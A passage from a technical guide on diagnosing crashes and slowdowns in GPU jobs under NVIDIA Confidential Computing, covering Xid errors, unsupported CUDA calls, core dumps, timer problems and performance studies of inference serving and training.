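| 95 | Memory error affecting several applications | Often hardware | Reset the GPU before restarting anything |
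| 119, 120 | The GPU's system processor failed or did not respond | Driver, firmware or hardware | Reset the GPU if the error persists |

The same Xid number can have several causes. NVIDIA lists seven possible causes for Xid 13, including an application bug, a driver error and overheating. Running the same program on a second GPU helps narrow them down. A bug is more likely if the error recurs there, while hardware is the most likely cause if the error occurs only on the first GPU.

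NVIDIA's current Xid catalogue is a spreadsheet with separate advice for tenants, who use a GPU but do not run the machine. *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* explains that some of the catalogue's rules apply only to particular combinations of Xids, so an engineer should save the complete messages and nearby log entries, along with the GPU model and driver version. The driver may also log Xid 154, which gives the recommended recovery action. The tenant should check for virtual-machine restrictions before attempting a reset. Under CC, a reset also wipes the GPU's memory and encryption keys.

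### Finding the failing operation

Setting `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1` before the program starts makes the CPU wait for each kernel to finish, so the traceback should point to the operation that failed. NVIDIA's CC documents do not mention this setting, but it should work in CC-on because the waiting happens in software inside the CVM.

The setting is less precise with CUDA graphs, which combine many kernels into one launch, so the engineer should turn graphs off first. The setting also changes the program's timing, so if the crash disappears when it is on, one kernel may be using data before another has finished writing it.

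Once the engineer knows which kernel failed, they can add an assertion to test a suspected cause. For example, `assert(token < num_tokens)` stops the kernel when a token number is too large and prints the source line, block and thread. PyTorch's indexing kernels already contain similar checks, so an invalid token number may cause an assertion failure instead of an illegal-address error.

A kernel can also call `printf`, but the text stays in a GPU buffer until the CPU next synchronises with the GPU, and a crash can destroy it. NVIDIA does not document assertions or `printf` under CC, but a single-threaded kernel is enough to test both. Printing positions and sizes is better than printing tensor values, which could reveal weights or prompts.

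The next step is to make the failing case smaller. If one prompt in a batch of eight causes the crash, testing half of the remaining prompts each time finds it in three runs. The engineer can then reduce the number of GPUs, the number of layers and the prompt length, changing one at a time and starting a new process after each crash. If a single operation still fails when run alone on random inputs of the same shape, the engineer can move it to a debug environment with substitute weights.

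### Checking for invalid values

Some faulty kernels finish without an error but produce infinities or NaNs ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero). These values spread through later layers, so the final output does not show where they began. An engineer can find the source by checking each layer's output with PyTorch's `torch.isfinite`. If layer 17 receives valid numbers and produces a NaN, the fault is in that layer.

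Reading the check result on the CPU after every layer makes the program wait and adds a small encrypted transfer. A better method is to store one flag per layer on the GPU and copy all the flags together at the end. Often only the number of the first bad layer needs to be sent to a researcher outside the CVM.

This check misses results that are wrong but finite. The engineer can find those by running one small input through the same layers on the CPU and looking for the first layer where the CPU and GPU outputs differ by more than rounding error.

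### Calls that CC does not support

The clearest CC failures are calls that return `CUDA_ERROR_NOT_SUPPORTED`. NVIDIA's operations guide lists these calls for the single-GPU CC mode and Protected PCIe, but not for Blackwell's newer multi-GPU mode.

| Operation | Example | Fails in | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning existing CPU memory | `cudaHostRegister` | Both modes | Turn off the library's pinning option |
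| Copying between CPU memory and CUDA arrays | `cudaMemcpy2DToArray` | Both modes | Use ordinary GPU buffers |
| Importing memory or synchronisation objects from outside CUDA | `cuImportExternalMemory` | Both modes | Keep the data inside CUDA |
| Sharing GPU memory between processes | `cudaIpcGetMemHandle` | Protected PCIe | Put the work in one process |
| Multicast, which writes to several GPUs at once | `cuMulticastCreate` | Both modes | Turn off the feature that uses it |
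| Explicit GPU-to-GPU copy calls | `cudaMemcpyPeer` | Both modes | In Protected PCIe, enable peer access and call `cudaMemcpyAsync` |

CUDA arrays store data in a special layout for images. According to NVIDIA's R580 notes, copying to or from one may require rearranging the data during the encrypted transfer, which CC does not support. The last row can be misleading because direct copies between GPUs do work in Protected PCIe, but only through the ordinary copy functions.

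A library may return its own general error instead of the original error code. NVIDIA's image- and signal-processing library, NPP, may fail under CC because parts of it use pinned memory.

A mismatch between the CUDA toolkit and the driver can also cause failures. On ordinary machines, CUDA's minor-version and forward compatibility let some programs run on a driver older than their toolkit expects. CC mode supports neither, so a container that works elsewhere can fail in a CVM. NVIDIA does not say what error to expect. The fix is to use a toolkit that the installed driver supports directly.

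### Protected PCIe errors that look like bugs

Two limitations of Protected PCIe produce the same errors as a faulty kernel. One affects a process that imports GPU memory from another process. If the memory belongs to a GPU that is not visible to the importing process, a later copy between the CPU and that memory may fail with `cudaErrorLaunchFailure`. The error is asynchronous, so it can appear well after the import. An engineer can check which GPUs `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` exposes and repeat the test with all GPUs visible.

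The other limitation affects kernels that synchronise across several GPUs. A kernel launched with `cudaLaunchCooperativeKernelMultiDevice` fails with `cudaErrorIllegalAddress` if it calls `multi_grid_group::sync`. An engineer could wrongly attribute this error to a bad array index. The program can avoid it by splitting the work into separate kernels and synchronising between them.

### When encrypted transfers or the driver connection stop

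Three other failures affect the connection between the CVM and the GPU, and recovering from them destroys more of the job.

| Cause | Symptom | Recovery | What the recovery destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encryption counter runs out | Transfers do not complete and the application crashes | Restart the CVM | Everything in CPU and GPU memory, and the encryption keys |
| The persistence daemon stops | `nvidia-smi` prints "No devices were found" | Reset the GPU, which may require restarting the CVM | Everything in GPU memory, and in CPU memory if the CVM restarts |
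| Someone sets the ready state back to zero | The driver does not load | Reset the whole virtual machine | Everything in CPU and GPU memory |

After any of these recoveries, the weight owner has to attest the machine again before the weights can be loaded again. Under Protected PCIe, a launch failure or illegal-address error usually requires only a new process, though everything the old process held in CPU and GPU memory is lost.

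Encrypted transfers on the H100 stop when a virtual copy engine runs out of initialisation vectors (IVs). AES-GCM, the cipher that protects transfers, needs a different IV for each message under the same key, because reusing one could expose data. The H100 generates 96-bit IVs in a fixed sequence for each virtual copy engine. A full 96-bit counter would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages per second, so presumably only part of the IV counts messages. NVIDIA's release notes do not give the length of that part. If it were 32 bits, 10,000 messages per second would exhaust it in about five days.

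NVIDIA's R550 notes list restarting the CVM as the only remedy. The R580 notes recommend rotating keys frequently in modes that support it, although rotation can pause transfers. In that release, neither Protected PCIe nor Blackwell's single-GPU mode supported rotation.

NVIDIA lists no CUDA error code or Xid for IV exhaustion, so the pattern of failures is the best evidence. If a job always fails after roughly the same number of transfers, and restarting the CVM resets the count, it is reasonable to suspect exhaustion. If exhaustion is the cause, doubling the transfer rate with a test program should roughly halve the time to failure. A long-running job in a mode without key rotation should save checkpoints to encrypted storage and restart its CVM on a schedule.

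On an ordinary GPU, the driver can close its connection to the GPU when no program is running and open a new one later. In confidential computing mode, a new connection requires a GPU reset, so the `nvidia-persistenced` daemon keeps a reference to the GPU open to stop the driver from closing the connection.

A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is nvidia-persistenced necessary for confidential computing?* reports that stopping `nvidia-persistenced` made the GPU disappear from `nvidia-smi`, and that restarting the daemon did not bring it back. The symptom looks like a failed card, so an engineer should check the service's history with `journalctl -u nvidia-persistenced` before reporting a hardware fault.

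A reset is necessary only if someone has cleared the ready-state flag. If nobody has set the flag yet, the driver is already loaded, and setting the flag is enough.

A firmware bug can also look like a hardware failure. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for eight-GPU Hopper servers can make a GPU drop off the PCIe bus during boot in Protected PCIe mode. According to the R580 notes, a reboot restores the GPU and version 1.7.0 fixes the problem. The operator should therefore check the firmware version before replacing the GPU.

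### Checking memory with Compute Sanitizer

Compute Sanitizer is often the quickest way to find an illegal access without a debugger. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* describes four tools:

- **memcheck** finds accesses that are out of bounds or misaligned.
- **initcheck** finds reads of GPU memory that the program has not written to.
- **synccheck** finds incorrect use of thread synchronisation.
- **racecheck** finds threads that access the same shared memory in an unsafe order.

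NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 2026.3 state that racecheck does not work under CC. They list no restriction for the other three Compute Sanitizer tools, so those probably work. The notes do not distinguish between CC-on and devtools modes, so an engineer who needs racecheck should plan to run it with CC off, using substitute weights.

The command `compute-sanitizer python job.py` runs a program under memcheck, the default tool. When memcheck can trace an invalid access exactly, it reports the thread, memory address and access size, plus the source line if the developer compiled the kernel with `-lineinfo`. If the report comes from the GPU's own fault detection, it may not identify the thread or line.

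PyTorch's memory management can hide errors from memcheck because a write past the end of one tensor may land inside the same memory segment and appear valid. Setting `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING=1` gives each tensor its own allocation and makes these errors easier to catch.

Programs run much more slowly under these tools, but the options `--kernel-name`, `--launch-skip` and `--launch-count` can limit the checks to the suspected kernel. CUDA 13.1 added a faster version of memcheck, in which the compiler builds the checks into the program. NVIDIA's *Developer Tools & Techniques* notes that this requires recompiling and uses extra registers and stack space. The extra registers can stop a kernel from launching, with the message "too many resources requested for launch".

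With the option `--report-api-errors all`, Memcheck can also report CUDA calls that fail inside a library. This is useful when a library returns only "internal error", because the report may reveal an unsupported call. The results can also include irrelevant errors. For example, with Linux drivers from 615.00 to 615.70, a program built with a toolkit older than CUDA 13.4 may produce an error about "fabric handle support".

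### Making and reading GPU core dumps

It is unclear whether GPU core dumps work in CC-on mode. The R550 notes listed GPU crash dumps as supported without naming a mode, but NVIDIA's cuda-gdb manual limits core dumps under CC to devtools mode.

The manual is newer and more specific, so engineers should assume that core dumps do not work in CC-on mode until a test dump succeeds. They should run this test before the real job, because if a rare crash produces no dump, they will have nothing to examine.

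There are several ways to create one:

- **After a GPU fault:** set `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION=1` before starting the program.
- **From a job that hangs:** set `CUDA_ENABLE_USER_TRIGGERED_COREDUMP=1` before starting it, then write to the pipe that CUDA creates.
- **From Compute Sanitizer:** add `--generate-coredump`, which saves a dump at the first error and stops the program. The tool disables ordinary CUDA core dumps while it is running.

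A full dump includes the GPU's main memory and the smaller memories that its threads use. If a model fills 156 GB, the file could be about that large, and writing it at 2 GB per second would take 78 seconds. The program may look frozen meanwhile. Setting `CUDA_COREDUMP_SHOW_PROGRESS=1` prints progress messages, which can keep an engineer or a monitoring script from killing the process and losing the dump.

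By default, CUDA also aborts the program and triggers a CPU core dump, which can contain the process's private memory. Adding `skip_abort` to `CUDA_COREDUMP_GENERATION_FLAGS` prevents this. Other values of the same setting reduce what the GPU dump contains:

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| `skip_global_memory` | Leaves out the GPU's main memory, where most weights are |
| `skip_shared_memory`, `skip_local_memory` | Leave out the memory used by groups of threads and by individual threads |
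| `skip_constbank_memory` | Leaves out constant memory, which can include kernel arguments |
| `faulted_contexts_only` | Saves only the CUDA contexts that had a fault |
| `log_only` | Writes no dump, only the type of fault, its location and the stack trace |

`log_only` may be enough to diagnose an illegal access. NVIDIA added it in CUDA 13.3, and it produces output only when `CUDA_LOG_FILE` or the progress setting is set. If the log does not explain the fault, a dump without global memory is a sensible next step. The engineer needs a full dump only when tensor contents matter. Even a reduced dump can hold sensitive values, so it should stay inside the CVM until someone has reviewed it.

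To open a dump, the engineer starts cuda-gdb and enters `target cudacore` followed by the filename. The debugger prints the type of fault, and `info cuda kernels` and `info cuda threads` show what was running. The variable `$errorpc` gives the instruction that caused the fault, which may differ from where the thread stopped. The debugger can show line numbers only if the program was compiled with `-lineinfo` or full debug information.

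Reading a dump does not require a GPU, so the weight owner can open it in a separate CPU-only CVM, and the production GPU can return to service.

### A Fourier transform that fails only under CC

A forum user reports in *cuFFT (libcufft) crashes on H100 in Confidential Computing (CC) mode* that PyTorch's Fourier transform failed on an H100 with driver 590.48.01. NVIDIA's Fourier-transform library, cuFFT, returned `CUFFT_INTERNAL_ERROR`. The user's tests help narrow down the cause step by step.

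1. **Could this be a late error from another kernel?** The user wrote a short C program that launched no kernels of its own. It failed when it asked cuFFT to estimate the working memory for a transform, and CUDA had no earlier error on record. This rules out an ordinary bug in the user's own kernels or in PyTorch.

2. **Is there evidence of faulty hardware?** The kernel log contained no Xid or other driver message, and 78 GB of GPU memory was free. An Xid 48 or 79 would have made hardware the main suspect. Without one, the search can stay with the software.

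3. **Can the GPU do other work?** Memory allocation, copies and a matrix multiplication all succeeded. A hardware fault that affects only cuFFT is very unlikely.

4. **Does the failure depend on the input or the library version?** Transforms of 256, 512, 1,024 and 4,096 values all failed, and so did an older version of cuFFT. An ordinary bug is still possible, but it would have to affect every size and both versions.

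5. **Does it happen with CC off?** The same library file worked on an H100 with CC off and on an older A100. This points strongly to a CC incompatibility.

The post first describes the working H100 in the last comparison as the same GPU, but later places it in a different computing environment. If it was a different machine, another difference in setup could explain the result. A fairer comparison would turn CC off on the failing machine, keep the same virtual machine image, and use only test data.

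The user suspected that CC was blocking cuFFT's requests for information about the GPU, such as its shared-memory size. A reply repeated this as fact, but neither post included a test of it. NVIDIA's operations guide and R580 notes do not list cuFFT as unsupported.

Running the C program under memcheck with `--report-api-errors all` could identify the cause by showing which call fails. A failed request for GPU information would support the user's explanation, while a failed call to `cudaHostRegister` would point to a documented CC limit. Either result would make a bug report to NVIDIA much more useful than "internal error" alone.

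Until a fix is available, the researcher can compute the same transform with matrix multiplication, which still works. For 512 real inputs, this takes a fixed table of 512 × 514 numbers, about 1 MB at four bytes each. The method does more arithmetic than cuFFT but gives the same result apart from rounding. The researcher can check the result against a Fourier transform on the CPU.

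## Diagnosing slow jobs

A slow job usually finishes without an error, so the first evidence is a time measurement. CC makes one of the most common GPU clocks unreliable, and an engineer who trusts it may optimise the wrong part of a program. Engineers can still diagnose most slowdowns in CC-on mode, because CC adds delay mainly where data or commands pass between processors, and much of that delay is visible in CPU clocks, GPU utilisation and power readings.

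### Clocks that work under CC

CUDA events mark the start and end of GPU work, and `cudaEventElapsedTime` returns the time between them. Asad and Grunseid report that under CC this function can return a negative number. They describe this as a deliberate restriction, meant to deny attackers a precise clock for side-channel attacks.

Other evidence points to a defect or an unfinished feature. NVIDIA's R580 notes list the function among those that "might be enabled in a future release", separately from the calls that are incompatible with CC. An NVIDIA developer's change to the company's TensorRT-LLM serving library, *Add globaltimer-based timing backend for autotuner profiling* (dhansen-nvidia, 2026), describes event timing as "unreliable" under CC and cites an NVIDIA bug-tracker entry. Programs can still read the GPU's global timer, which counts in nanoseconds, so blocking event timing alone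 would not stop an attacker from timing GPU work.

Several substitutes work without CUDA events or performance counters:

| Method | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| CPU clock | A whole phase, such as loading or generating 1,000 tokens | The program must wait for the GPU before reading the clock |
| GPU global timer | The time between two points in the GPU's work | Very short kernels need many repetitions |
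| Timestamps inside a kernel | Separate parts of one kernel | The timestamps slow the kernel down |
| NVTX ranges, which are named labels in the program | CPU phases, such as preparing a batch | They do not show when the GPU ran |
| System-call tracing | Requests from the program to the driver | It does not identify the kernel |

The CPU clock is the best starting point, because users care about tokens per second or seconds per training step. In PyTorch, the program should call `torch.cuda.synchronize()` before each reading. Otherwise it may measure only how long the CPU took to queue the work.

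TensorRT-LLM reads the global timer by launching a tiny kernel that saves the time before and after the work. The measured interval can include gaps between launches, which are longer under CC, so for a kernel that takes 10 microseconds it is better to time a hundred repetitions inside one CUDA graph. The developer's first test comparing the global timer with CUDA events was unreliable because both varied so much, so the median of many runs is safer than a single reading.

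Apache TVM's *In-kernel profiling with CudaProfiler* describes a way to time regions inside a kernel. The developer marks the start and end of each region, and one thread in each block writes the global time to a buffer. The program reads the buffer afterwards and turns it into a timeline. This method needs no counters, but someone should test it under CC before relying on it.

Asad and Grunseid also ran Nsight Systems under CC with a 595 driver. Its CUDA tracing turned off automatically, but its system-call tracing still worked and showed commands to the GPU's system processor as `ioctl` calls, which programs use to communicate with drivers. In another test, they attached a probe to the decryption function in OpenSSL, the encryption library that handles transfers between the GPU and CPU. While the GPU sent 8.25 GiB to the CPU, the probe recorded 17,505 calls covering 8.44 GiB. An administrator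 inside the CVM can use the same method to check how much encrypted data a job moves.

### When software picks the wrong kernel

An unreliable clock can also slow a job down directly. Many GPU libraries include several versions of the same operation and use an autotuner to time each one and keep the fastest. Suppose version A takes 40 microseconds and version B takes 25, but a faulty event timer reports −5 for A. The autotuner picks A, and every call takes 60% longer than it would with B.

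FlashInfer's *Autotuning* explains that this library of language-model kernels can save its tuning choices to a file and reuse them without measuring again. Before loading the file, FlashInfer checks the GPU model and several software versions, but the listed checks do not include the CC mode. A file written with a faulty timer can therefore keep slowing a job down after the timer is fixed. Rerunning the autotuner with the same file may not help, because it skips operations it has already tuned.

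Newer versions of FlashInfer and TensorRT-LLM detect CC and switch to the global timer. An engineer can also force the switch by setting `FLASHINFER_AUTOTUNE_TIMER=globaltimer` or `TLLM_PROFILING_TIMER=globaltimer`. Engineers should delete any tuning file from before the change so that the library measures everything again. Recent FlashInfer files record the two shortest times, and a negative or implausibly short one suggests that the measurements were faulty.

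FlashInfer's separate benchmarking tool does not have this protection. According to Smithery's *Guide for benchmarking FlashInfer kernels with CUPTI timing*, the tool uses CUPTI if available and CUDA events otherwise. CC may block CUPTI and distort CUDA event timings, so the tool's results are not a reliable measure of kernel speed in CC-on mode.

### Comparing the job with CC on and off

As with memory errors, running the same job with CC off shows whether CC is responsible. Asad and Grunseid did this in a study published through Confidential.ai, using a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Each pair of runs used the same disks, model files and GPUs, and differed only in the GPU's CC setting and whether the virtual machine was a TDX CVM. The results therefore include any delay that TDX causes on the CPU, which this method cannot separate from the GPU's share.

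A program can leave a GPU in a bad state, in which it reports 100% utilisation and draws more power but does less work. Testers measuring the overhead of CC rebooted between runs to avoid this. One early run without a reboot showed a 16% slowdown on a workload that actually slowed by 2%. If a machine has been running for days, it is therefore worth rebooting before blaming CC for a slowdown.

Measuring small differences also requires repeated runs, because single runs in the study varied by about two percentage points. The study's main result comes from five runs of each mode in each of two sessions, and the median slowdowns were 3.6% and 2.8%.

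Some runs traced individual launches, which required what the study calls "GPU debug mode". This is probably devtools mode, the only documented setting that fits, though the study doesn't use that name. Debug mode slowed the job, so the researchers used the traced runs only to see where time went and measured throughput in separate runs. Engineers who profile in devtools mode should also measure throughput separately.

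### What a launch costs

Under CC, the CPU sends each kernel launch through an encrypted command channel. The delay this adds to each launch accumulates in a program with many short kernels. Asad and Grunseid measured the delay with `cc_probe`, a small CUDA program that uses no Python or serving software. On one B200, a launch took 3.45 microseconds with CC off and 15.7 with it on. Waiting for the GPU to finish took almost the same time in both modes.

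The probe then simulated one step of a language model generating text for eight users at once, with one token per user. The simulated step had 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each and a final output layer, for 181 kernel launches in total. The probe ran the step in eager mode, where the CPU launches each kernel separately, and again as a single CUDA graph.

| Launch method | CC off | CC on | Slowdown |
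|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2,644 µs per step | 6,358 µs per step | 2.41× |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs per step | 2,589 µs per step | 1.04× |

The arithmetic in the GPU barely slowed down, so nearly all the extra time in eager mode came from submitting the work.

They then tried to explain a real slowdown in the same way. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, running on one B200 in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. With a batch of eight, its speed fell from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179:

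- With CC off, a step took 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms.
- With CC on, a step took 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms.
- The difference was 2.28 ms, which at about 12 microseconds each implies roughly 185 launches.

A count of 185 launches is plausible because vLLM splits its CUDA graph at every attention layer. However, the researchers calculated that number from the slowdown and did not report a separate count, so its plausibility does not confirm their model.

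The probe's own results do not fit the model well. Its eager run slowed by 3,714 microseconds over 181 launches, or about 20 microseconds per launch. At 12 microseconds per launch, the model would have predicted a slowdown of about 2,200 microseconds. If each vLLM launch slowed as much as the probe's did, the same 2.28 ms would imply only about 111 launches.

Launch times also differ between machines. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch with all eight GPUs assigned to one CVM. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, a company that serves models on confidential GPUs, measured 7.4 microseconds on a B300 with CC off and 26 with it on (*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, 2026). On Hopper, a launch took only about twice as long with CC on.

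Later in their paper, Asad and Grunseid attribute the same vLLM slowdown to copies that no longer overlap with computation. Launches and copies may both contribute, but then launches cannot account for the full 2.28 ms.

To check whether kernel launches explain a job's slowdown, an engineer can measure the number of launches per step and the time each launch takes on the confidential machine. Nsight Systems can count the launches with CC off and random weights of the same shapes. A short program can find the launch time by timing 10,000 empty kernels with the CPU clock. If the job makes 400 launches per step and each takes 15 microseconds longer with CC on, launches can account for about 6 ms of the slowdown per step. If the step is 20 ms slower, most of the delay comes from somewhere else.

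If kernel launches are slowing the job, CUDA graphs are the main fix. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM in eager mode, without CUDA graphs, added 25 to 35 percentage points to its CC overhead. Larger batches also help because each launch then does more work. On eight B300s, CC increased Kimi K2.6's time per token by 118% with one short request, but by 49% with 32 long ones.

### From symptom to cause

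Together with throughput, the utilisation and power readings from `nvidia-smi` narrow the search considerably.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation and low power | Copies no longer overlap with computation | Turn asynchronous scheduling off | Use serving software with a background copy worker, or leave the setting off |
| Slow at small batch sizes, and much slower in eager mode | Launch costs | Count the launches with CC off | Use CUDA graphs and larger batches |
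| High utilisation but low throughput on several GPUs | Traffic between GPUs | Split the model across fewer GPUs | Keep the narrower split if the model fits |
| 100% utilisation, high power and low throughput, even on one GPU | A GPU left in a bad state | Reboot and repeat the run | Reboot between measurements |
| Slow loading, then normal speed | Encrypted transfers or a slow loader | Divide the model's size by the loading time | Use a parallel loader and turn pinning off |
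| GPU work pauses at intervals | Key rotation | Record the pauses and compare them with CUPTI's rotation records | Move less data; no published test shows a fix |
| A sudden jump in waiting time as load rises | The server has reached its limit | Test several load levels in both modes | Send fewer requests to each GPU |

Utilisation can mislead because `nvidia-smi` counts the GPU as busy whenever any kernel is running, even one that is waiting for data from another GPU. Power draw is a useful second reading because it falls when the GPU is idle between steps.

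### Low utilisation: lost overlap

After each step, the serving program copies the new tokens to the CPU. On an ordinary machine, this copy runs in the background while the CPU prepares the next step. Under CC, the function that starts the copy may not return until the copy finishes. The CPU then submits the next step late, which leaves the GPU idle.

Asad and Grunseid saw this in SGLang, another serving program, with the model Qwen3-8B. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 39%, utilisation fell from 74% to 57%, and power fell from 687 to 543 watts. With 16 requests, throughput fell by 34%. If a fixed launch overhead were the only cause, the percentage would normally shrink as the batch grew. An engineer can use this difference to tell the two causes apart with only a CPU clock.

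Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, examined a similar loss in vLLM on a B300. Qwen3.6-27B, serving 128 simultaneous requests, lost 26% of its throughput under CC. They used PyTorch's profiler, which can time operations from the CPU side. Allocating a new buffer and copying a small amount of data to the GPU took 1,389 microseconds under CC and 32 without it. The profile contained 1,138 of these calls, enough to account for almost the entire slowdown.

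Tests by Yin and Wang make it doubtful that the small copies themselves are slow. Neither combining some of the copies nor reusing buffers helped much. A CPU profiler attributes waiting time to whichever call is waiting, so some of those 1,389 microseconds may be time spent waiting for earlier work to finish. Yin and Wang infer from timings in the CVM that setting up a copy takes about 330 microseconds, which leaves roughly 1,000 unexplained. They suggest tracing with CUPTI or Nsight next.

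Turning asynchronous scheduling off made a much larger difference:

| vLLM on a B300, 128 requests | CC off | CC on |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous scheduling (the default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Synchronous scheduling | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Setting one option, `--no-async-scheduling`, recovered 57% of the throughput lost to CC. With synchronous scheduling in both modes, CC added only 0.36 ms to a step of about 27 ms. Asad and Grunseid found nearly the same difference, 0.33 to 0.36 ms, with a 120-billion-parameter model whose design requires SGLang to turn overlap off. This agreement across different GPUs suggests that launches add little time when a large model uses CUDA graphs, and that lost overlap was the main problem in Yin and Wang's job.

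Synchronous scheduling gives up useful overlap, so a better fix is to move the blocking copy to a background thread so that the main thread can keep submitting work. With this change and NVIDIA's other patches for SGLang, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of under 1% for a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU at every load they tried. The worst result, with long prompts and long answers, was 6.5%. NVIDIA reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s with similar changes.

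Yin and Wang tested a background thread in vLLM too, and they write in their abstract that it recovered "up to 92%" of the gap. In their table, the thread raised throughput with 512 requests from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 with CC off. That is 92% of the speed without CC, but the thread closed only about half of the gap. They ran this test once and lost access to the machine before they could repeat it.

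The right scheduling setting can depend on the GPU. Yin and Wang found almost no difference between asynchronous and synchronous scheduling under CC on an H200, a Hopper GPU. An engineer should first check whether the serving software already has a background copy worker, then test both settings on the actual machine.

Two other features lose some of their benefit under CC. Speculative decoding, in which a program guesses several tokens and then checks them together, needs extra exchanges between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised CC's overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. According to NVIDIA's R580 notes, Programmatic Dependent Launch, which lets one kernel start before the previous one ends, will not produce the expected overlap under CC. A job that uses either feature may run faster with it turned off.

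### High utilisation: traffic between GPUs

Large models often use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs. The GPUs must combine their results after every layer, and on Blackwell, CC encrypts this traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that direct transfer speeds between B200s were 11% to 18% lower with CC on, and that a small write took 14.5 microseconds, compared with 3.7 with CC off.

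For small messages, encryption may not be the main cause. Verma and Drean found that each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 longer on Hopper, even though Hopper does not encrypt the traffic. They suspect set-up work in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Running NVIDIA's `nccl-tests` benchmark with messages of different sizes can separate the two kinds of delay. A delay that stays at the same number of microseconds probably comes from set-up, while one that stays at the same percentage for large messages probably comes from reduced bandwidth.

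Splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduces both overheads. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, and lost about 3% under CC on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as the eight. Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6 with one request at a time and kept 59% of the throughput under CC on four GPUs, but 46% on eight. Two copies of a model on four GPUs each may therefore serve users better than one copy on eight, if each copy fits in memory.

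The slowdown is also greater for jobs with short answers, because reading a prompt requires much larger exchanges than generating a token. In the MiniMax test with 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Many evaluations ask for a short answer to a long question, so a researcher who tests the server with long answers could badly underestimate how long such an evaluation will take.

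When prompts are also long, Asad and Grunseid recommend splitting the work by request and by expert instead of splitting each layer. With layers split across two GPUs, one model's loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a second model without that split, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. The two models differed in other ways, so the opposite trends are better evidence than the exact figures.

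Training also depends heavily on traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that CC made training steps on eight B200s 11% to 13% longer for two well-configured models, and 24% longer when one of them used an 8-bit number format. Verma and Drean, using different software and models, measured training throughput losses of 18% to 21% when updating all the weights and 30% to 32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less computation per step but has most of the same fixed overhead.

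If a job is slow on a Protected PCIe machine, the version of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, is a simple cause to rule out. NVIDIA warns that version 2.26.2 can slow applications on these machines by up to 10%. Version 2.26.3 fixes the problem.

### Slow loading

Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large encrypted transfers to one B200. The encryption used roughly three-quarters of a CPU core. Adding CPU threads did not help. With 16 threads sharing one CUDA context, transfers to the GPU slowed to 5.4 GB per second.

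Yin and Wang found that on a B300 with CC on, one context moved 11 GB/s, while several processes, each with its own context, together moved 34 GB/s. With CC off, one context could move 55 GB/s. An engineer who adds contexts has to stay within CC's limit on them.

A slow start can come mainly from the model loader rather than from encryption. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, with vLLM's default loader. At 11 GB per second, the transfer alone should take about six seconds, so most of the delay came from how the loader read, prepared and submitted the data.

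| Loader, with CC on | Loading time on a B300 |
|---|---|
| Default | 287 s |
| Default with eight threads | 57 s |
| `fastsafetensors`, a faster loader | 36 s |
| Eight reusable CUDA contexts | 20 s |
| The same contexts, created in advance | 8 s |

The paper's abstract calls this a "34x model-load slowdown", but all five results are with CC on, so they show how much time a better loader can save, not how much CC adds. The changes in the second and third rows need no new code, so they are the obvious ones to try first.

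Pinned memory, which normally speeds up transfers, is another common cause of slow jobs under CC. Verma and Drean found that CC cut the speed of pinned transfers to a B300 from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11. Transfers from ordinary memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB per second, so they were faster than pinned transfers under CC. TensorRT-LLM now uses ordinary memory for some transfers under CC.

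The same slow path affects programs that move data during the job. Some servers save a model's key-value cache in CPU memory and restore it when a user returns. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, CC increased the wait for the first token after a restore from 405 to 935 ms. Turning off asynchronous scheduling reduced the wait to 413 ms, probably because the restore no longer competed with other copies. On an RTX Pro 6000, another Blackwell GPU, saving only blocks the server had already used at least twice reduced the wait from 1,615 to 544 ms.

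### Periodic stalls

A job that runs well but pauses at intervals may be waiting for new encryption keys. According to NVIDIA's notes for CUPTI 12.9, key rotation stops all traffic that uses the old key. The affected channels finish their current work and accept nothing new until the rotation is complete. The application receives no notice, so the pause appears only as an unusually long launch or copy.

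CUPTI 12.9 added a record type, `CUpti_ActivityConfidentialComputeRotation`, with a timestamp for each stage of a rotation. A profiler can place these timestamps on its timeline to show whether rotations coincide with the pauses. However, CUPTI probably does not work in CC-on mode on recent drivers, so these records may be available only in devtools mode or with an older driver.

Without CUPTI, the program can use a background thread to time a tiny kernel, a small copy in each direction and a short CPU calculation every 10 ms, and record the results. If only the GPU operations pause, key rotation is a plausible cause. If the CPU calculation pauses too, the operator's machine has probably paused the CVM briefly, and changing the GPU code will not help.

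If a mode does not support key rotation, as with Protected PCIe on the R580 driver, regular pauses must have another cause, such as saving checkpoints or overheating.

No published study measures how long a key rotation takes or tests a way to shorten it. If the timing of rotations depends on how heavily the job uses each key, moving less data between the CPU and GPU should make them less frequent. Rotating less often would reduce the interruptions, but NVIDIA recommends frequent rotation for security, so the weight owner should decide how often to rotate.

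### Comparing results at the right load

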